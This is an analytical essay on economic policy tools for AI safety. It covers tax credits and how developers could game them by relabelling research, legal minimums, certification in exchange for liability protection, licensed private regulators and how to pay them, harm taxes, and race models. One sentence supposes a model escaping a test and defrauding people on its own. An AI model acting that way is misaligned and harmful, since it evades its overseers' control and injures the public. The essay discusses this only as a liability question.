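*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress create a tax credit worth 25 per cent of a developer's spending on qualifying research. To claim it, the developer would have to spend more on such research than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions where security requires), and keep a public policy on how it manages dangerous capabilities. The credit would expire after ten years, which would force Congress to review it. The Treasury and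 the Internal Revenue Service would run it, with advice from technical agencies.

The argument for a credit is that safety research benefits the public and other developers, while the company that does it bears the whole cost. A 25% credit would reduce the developer's cost for a $10m project to $7.5m.

Qualifying research covers eight areas, including protection against attacks, keeping AI systems in line with human values, data privacy, and ways for people and AI to work together. All eight earn the same 25 per cent, so a developer will tend to choose areas that also help it sell its product, such as making a chatbot easier to work with, over research on dangers that its customers never see.

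In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel explains the group's formula with an imaginary developer that has $1bn of income and $40m of qualifying spending. Its credit is 25 per cent of $40m, or $10m. Haykel also calls this $10m a "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income, but a $10m credit cuts the tax bill by $10m, while exempting $10m of income from the 21 per cent federal tax on company profits saves only $2.1m. Congress would have to choose between the two. It would also have to decide how to treat developers that make losses and owe no tax. Haykel suggests giving them a credit that the government pays in cash or that they can sell.

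### What a developer could gain by renaming research

Suppose a developer spent $100m on qualifying research last year and does so again this year. It has not increased its spending, so it gets no credit. Its accountants then rename $20m of capability research, meaning work that makes the model more powerful, as safety research. Qualifying spending now appears to have risen to $120m. Haykel's formula applies the 25 per cent to the whole amount, so the credit is

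25% × $120m = $30m

The developer has earned $30m by renaming $20m of work it was doing anyway. The result depends heavily on how Congress writes the rule.

| How the law calculates the saving | Saving if the developer reports $100m, $m | Saving if it reports $120m, $m |
|---|---|---|
| Credit of 25% on all qualifying spending | 0 | 30 |
| Credit of 25% on the increase only | 0 | 5 |
| 25% of all qualifying spending exempt from a 21% tax | 0 | 6.3 |

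Under the first rule, renaming just $1m of other spending as safety research would earn the developer about $25m, because any increase qualifies all of its safety spending for the credit. A developer could also exploit the yearly baseline without renaming anything, by alternating its spending between $80m and $120m. It would collect $30m every other year, whereas a developer that spent a steady $100m on the same total research would never qualify. Paying only on the increase would cut the $30m to $10m.

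*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a broader scheme that would combine a credit for safety research with tax breaks for customers who buy safe AI products. It would also take back tax benefits from developers that turn out to be unsafe. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI systems powerful than in making them safe, because developers collect the rewards of powerful systems while the public bears the worst risks.

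Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, accepts that the most serious objection to such a credit is the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research, and says the proposal includes attestation and audits for this reason. Arbel also doubts that developers would cheat. They already have enough reason to fund capability research, Arbel argues, and the subsidy would be modest while exposure would damage their reputation, so an elaborate scheme to divert the money would be "economically irrational".

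This reply works better against developers diverting money than against developers renaming existing research as safety work. Renaming research requires only a plausible description of the work, and no researchers have to move. If auditors caught one false claim in five, the fine would have to exceed $120m, on top of repayment, to make a false $30m claim unprofitable. Still, a developer with revenue of $10bn might reasonably decide that $30m was not worth the risk of a scandal.

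But a credit too small to be worth cheating for may also be too small to change what a developer does. Suppose a research director can assign a team that costs $10m to either safety or capability, and the credit cuts the cost of the safety project by $2.5m. If the capability project would bring in $30m more profit, the director will choose it anyway. The credit changes the decision only if the capability project's advantage is less than $2.5m. A shortage of skilled safety researchers would weaken the effect further, since a subsidy can't quickly produce more of them.

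Arbel answers that the credit only has to influence where a developer assigns its next team or batch of chips, and that safety budgets are so low that small shifts would matter. The precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Those companies were not short of money either, but hundreds of treatments won approval in the following decades. This suggests that a credit can redirect rich companies' research, but it gives less reason to expect that audits would work, because a drug for a rare disease needs a regulator's approval before it counts as a success, and safety research has no equivalent test. Arbel notes that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, even when the developer has done no specific safety work.

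Arbel would also give customers a credit of perhaps 10 per cent on what they pay for AI services that hold a safety certificate. The credit rewards the finished product, so a developer gains nothing by relabelling other costs as safety work, and foreign developers could earn it too. Suppose a certified developer with $10bn of revenue raised its prices by 5 per cent to pay for $500m of safety work. After the credit, its customers would still pay 5.5 per cent less than before, so few would leave. But the credit would cost taxpayers about $1.05bn a year, more than twice the cost of the safety work, and it would improve safety only if developers had to make their services safer to get the certificate.

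### OpenAI's promise and minimum spending

A developer can also promise to devote a fixed share of its resources to safety. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team and both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Arbel puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent.

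Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise, and it was weaker than it sounded. It covered 20 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had in 2023, so if the company's total later grew fivefold, the promised amount would have been only 4 per cent of the new total.

A legislature could turn such a promise into a legal minimum. Every developer would then face the same cost, so none would fall behind by being careful. But developers would be far more tempted to relabel research than under a tax credit. Suppose the law required one-third of research spending to go to safety, and a developer spent $150m out of a $3bn research budget. To comply, it could redirect $850m from other research to safety, or relabel $850m of existing work as safety research. It could also shrink its research budget on paper by recording its large training runs as production costs. If that budget fell to $450m,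 its $150m would meet the requirement without any change in its safety work. American health insurers met their minimum-spending rule largely by letting medical claims rise, and claims are easier to define than safety research.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

A reward for passing an inspection can be given without knowing what the developer spent. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. One that earned a certificate could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its model. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could also withdraw the certificate. The commission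 could withdraw the licence of a body that ignored violations.

Suppose a developer expects misuse of its model to cost it $50m a year in damages and legal fees. If certification removes that liability and costs $20m a year, joining saves the developer $30m a year. If courts rarely held developers responsible for misuse and the expected cost was only $5m, it would stay out. The reward is only as large as the liability it removes. This is awkward for Ball, because the reward depends on the threat of lawsuits, which he thinks are a poor way to govern misuse.

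Ball argues against them by comparing AI with other basic technologies. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company, and nobody blames the electricity supplier for a crime committed with a computer. Intelligence is useful for almost anything, so a court would struggle to say which misuses a developer should have foreseen. Victims would also tend to sue whichever company had the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba, which is Chinese, and Anthropic, which is American. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target for an American lawsuit, however small its part.

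Ball acknowledges that telephone and electricity companies got this protection in exchange for regulation, and that many such industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Giving AI developers similar protection is fair to the public only if the certifier's standard requires as much caution as fear of lawsuits would have produced. Suppose a further safeguard costs $5m a year and would prevent $15m of claims. A developer that has to pay those claims will install it, but a certified developer has no financial reason to do so unless the standard requires it. Ball would leave developers liable for harm that they cause more directly, for example if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people on its own.

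California has adopted a weaker reward than Ball's complete protection. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that developers do not need an audit to do business in the state, but having one can help reduce their legal liability. Developers may find it hard to value this benefit before a court has decided a case.

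The rules for auditors are stricter. From January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct audits covered by the laws, though an executive order of 18 September brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the matter being audited.

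### Licensed private regulators and how to pay them

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes making private oversight compulsory. In a scheme she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the government sets a required outcome, such as that a model not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Private regulators then compete to turn that outcome into tests and technical rules, and each developer must hire one of them. A private regulator whose methods do not achieve the outcome loses its licence.

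Hadfield argues that private companies should be involved because developers hold most of the knowledge about AI models and governments cannot invent new tests fast enough. Competing private regulators could raise private money to develop them. The danger is that developers will choose the regulator that demands the least. Hadfield replies that a lax regulator would lose its licence and therefore its whole business, and that private regulators are probably no more likely to serve the industry than public officials, who have their own reasons to please it.

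That reply depends on the government noticing the laxity. Within a year or two, it could compare the accident rates of self-driving cars with those of human drivers. For biological weapons, there may be no outcome to observe until it is too late, so the government would have to judge the private regulators' tests directly. That requires some of the expertise it lacked.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should pay such regulators. In the model, a private regulator chooses between good methods, which catch an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time, and cheap methods, which cost it 1 unit less and catch nobody. Developers see the regulator's choice before deciding how to behave, and in the important case they behave safely only when the methods are good. The government has 1.2 units to offer for each developer.

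| Payment rule | Regulator's profit with good methods | Regulator's profit with cheap methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 for catching a violation | −1.0 | 0 |
| 1.2 unless the regulator misses a violation | 0.2 | 0 |

If a regulator earns a bounty for each violation it catches, it loses money by investing in good methods, because they deter developers from unsafe behavior and leave it no violations to catch. Regulators therefore choose cheap methods, and developers go back to being unsafe. The second rule pays for deterrence by letting the regulator keep the 1.2 units unless the government finds a violation it missed, which happens when it uses cheap methods.

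In the model, the government always finds that violation. If it found only one in five, a regulator with cheap methods would keep 0.96 units on average, compared with the 0.2 it could earn with good ones. The government would have to offer more than 5 units to make good methods more profitable. The second rule also fails at this payment if developers behave unsafely whatever the regulator does. Bova and colleagues warn against simply raising the payment, because very generous payments also produce strict regulation where the risk is low. They simulated 50 regulators and 50 developers that copied their more successful peers. Only about four companies compete at the frontier of AI, and they may plan further ahead than the simulated developers.

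### Taxes on harm, and insurance

A tax equal to the harm that an AI system causes would give its developer the same reason to be careful as full liability would. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows that such a tax can fail even if the developer can pay it in full, because the developer may be more optimistic than everyone else.

Suppose a developer would earn $300m by releasing a model. Society expects the release to cause $500m of harm, but the developer expects only $100m. If the law makes the developer pay for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to pay $100m and releases the model. An advance charge of $500m, based on society's estimate, would stop the release. But Guerreiro and colleagues find that advance charges can lead the developer to experiment too much before release, and the regulator cannot easily correct this because it does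 not know what the developer believes.

Limited liability makes the problem worse. A developer that expects a fifth of the true harm, and could pay for only half of what it expects, would take account of a tenth of the true harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator control releases directly. The regulator would either approve an AI model or order a trial and set the number of users. After a trial, it would use the results to decide whether to allow a full release or withdraw the AI model. In their economic model, this produces the best outcome as judged by society's beliefs, so if the optimistic developer was right, the regulator would block a useful product. The economic model also has only one developer and assumes that a release can be undone after the trial. That assumption is reasonable for an AI model that runs on the developer's own computers, but a developer cannot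 take back one it has published for anyone to download.

Insurance could help pay for harm that a developer cannot afford, though its history gives some reason for caution. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, after American courts had widened liability in unpredictable ways, vaccine makers, day-care providers and town governments found insurance unaffordable or unavailable. An insurer of AI developers would be uncertain about both the risks and how courts would rule. Hadfield raises insurance for a different case. If the law ever allowed AI agents, systems that act on their own, to make contracts and be sued in their own name, they would need assets or insurance to pay claims.

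A public compensation fund would avoid some of the cost of going to court. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid out in American injury lawsuits, compared with 85 per cent under a federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But the fund would not make developers more careful. If every developer paid the same amount into it, each would have as little reason to prevent its own accidents as reactor owners have under their shared charge.

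### Subsidising the more careful developer

Economists and computer scientists have also modeled how developers divide their money between safety and performance. None of these models has been tested on real developers, so they are more useful for finding ways a reward could go wrong than for predicting how well it would work.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked what happens when someone makes computing power cheaper for developers in a race. Each developer uses some of its computing power for performance, which improves its chance of winning, and the rest for safety. They write

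p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and Xₚ and Xₛ are the computing power used for each. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more computing power. The most important term, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

If a developer doubles its computing power for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, that factor is about 0.71. Odds of 9 to 1 then fall to 6.4 to 1, and the probability of avoiding disaster falls from 90 to 86 per cent. If θ were zero, the same doubling would raise the probability to about 93 per cent. Cheaper computing power for everyone therefore makes disaster more likely if safety gets much harder as performance improves.

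Subsidising only the more careful developer can make a disaster more likely, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. Suppose each of two developers has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, so the chance that both do is 81 per cent. If a subsidy raises the careful developer's chance to 95 per cent but its rival's falls to 80 per cent, the combined chance drops to 76 per cent. In some of the cases Jensen and colleagues simulated, subsidising the less careful developer worked better, because it reduced that developer's pressure to race and the careful one gave up little safety in response.

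The answer depends on what "careful" means. In those cases the careful developer was the one that expected to lose more from a disaster. If it is instead the one that believes safety is harder to achieve, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, then subsidising it is better when the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart. When their beliefs differ only a little, the subsidy can still reduce safety. A huge subsidy to either developer makes disaster very unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the winner can be careful without losing the race. This assumes the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that could earn more from a more powerful model might keep pushing for performance even without a rival. Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations exactly, so they checked each claim by computer for many sets of values and did not prove it.

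The subsidy in this model pays for computing power that a developer can use as it likes, while a tax credit is supposed to pay only for safety work. The warning applies to the credit to the extent that auditors cannot tell safety work from capability research, because a developer could then relabel its capability research as safety work and the credit would become a general subsidy for the race.

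### Rules for developers and for the firms that adapt their models

Many companies adapt a general AI model for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak safety rule that applies only to these companies can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of their model, the developer raises the model's safety to a level β₀, and the company that adapts it then raises it further, to β₁. Safer products bring in more revenue, and the two firms agree on how to divide it before either does any work. The cost of safety work rises with the square of the improvement, so each further step costs more than the last. If they split the revenue equally and all other constants are 1, their profits are

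Developer's profit = ½β₁ − β₀²

Adapting company's profit = ½β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Without a rule, the developer brings the product to 0.25 and the adapting company raises it to 0.5. The table compares this with the results under two possible rules.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Adapting company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
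| Adapting company must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and adapting company 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second rule makes the product less safe, even though the product was already safer than 0.4 without it. The rule guarantees the developer that the adapting company will bring the product up to 0.4, so the developer saves money by doing no safety work. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the adapting company alone reduces safety. The third rule leaves both firms better off. Each normally does too little safety work because it pays for all of its own work but receives only half of the extra revenue, and neither would trust the other to do more unless the law required it.

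Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied a similar chain, in which several competing firms use one developer's model, but found that a minimum standard for either the developer or the firms never reduced total investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their cost formula and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly.

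The order of events is probably part of the reason. In Tsoy's model, the developer does its safety work first and then negotiates its fee with each firm. If it has done little, the firms will have to spend more to meet the standard, so they will agree only to a lower fee. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer's share of the revenue is already settled, so neglecting safety costs it much less. Which model is closer to the truth depends on contracts that developers rarely publish. A standard that applied to both kinds of firm would be the safer choice, since it does well in Laufer and colleagues' model and neither part of it backfires in Tsoy's.

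Tsoy's results are also relevant to tax credits. If the firms that use a model already do their own safety work, subsidising the developer can leave the total unchanged, because the firms cut back as the developer does more. Subsidising the firms would then work better. Subsidising the developer raises the total only once the developer does so much safety work that the firms have stopped doing any. Higher fines for accidents also increase investment in the model, though they reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI.

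Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce every standard perfectly, that all the firms using the model are alike, and that the model does not transform their industry. He also leaves out catastrophic risks. He considers accidents such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, which become predictably rarer as the developer trains on more data. The agency loses customers over such accidents, so it will pay more for a safer model, and the developer earns something by providing one. If someone used the same model to plan a biological attack, the agency would lose little more than anyone else, so it has no reason to pay the developer to prevent that.
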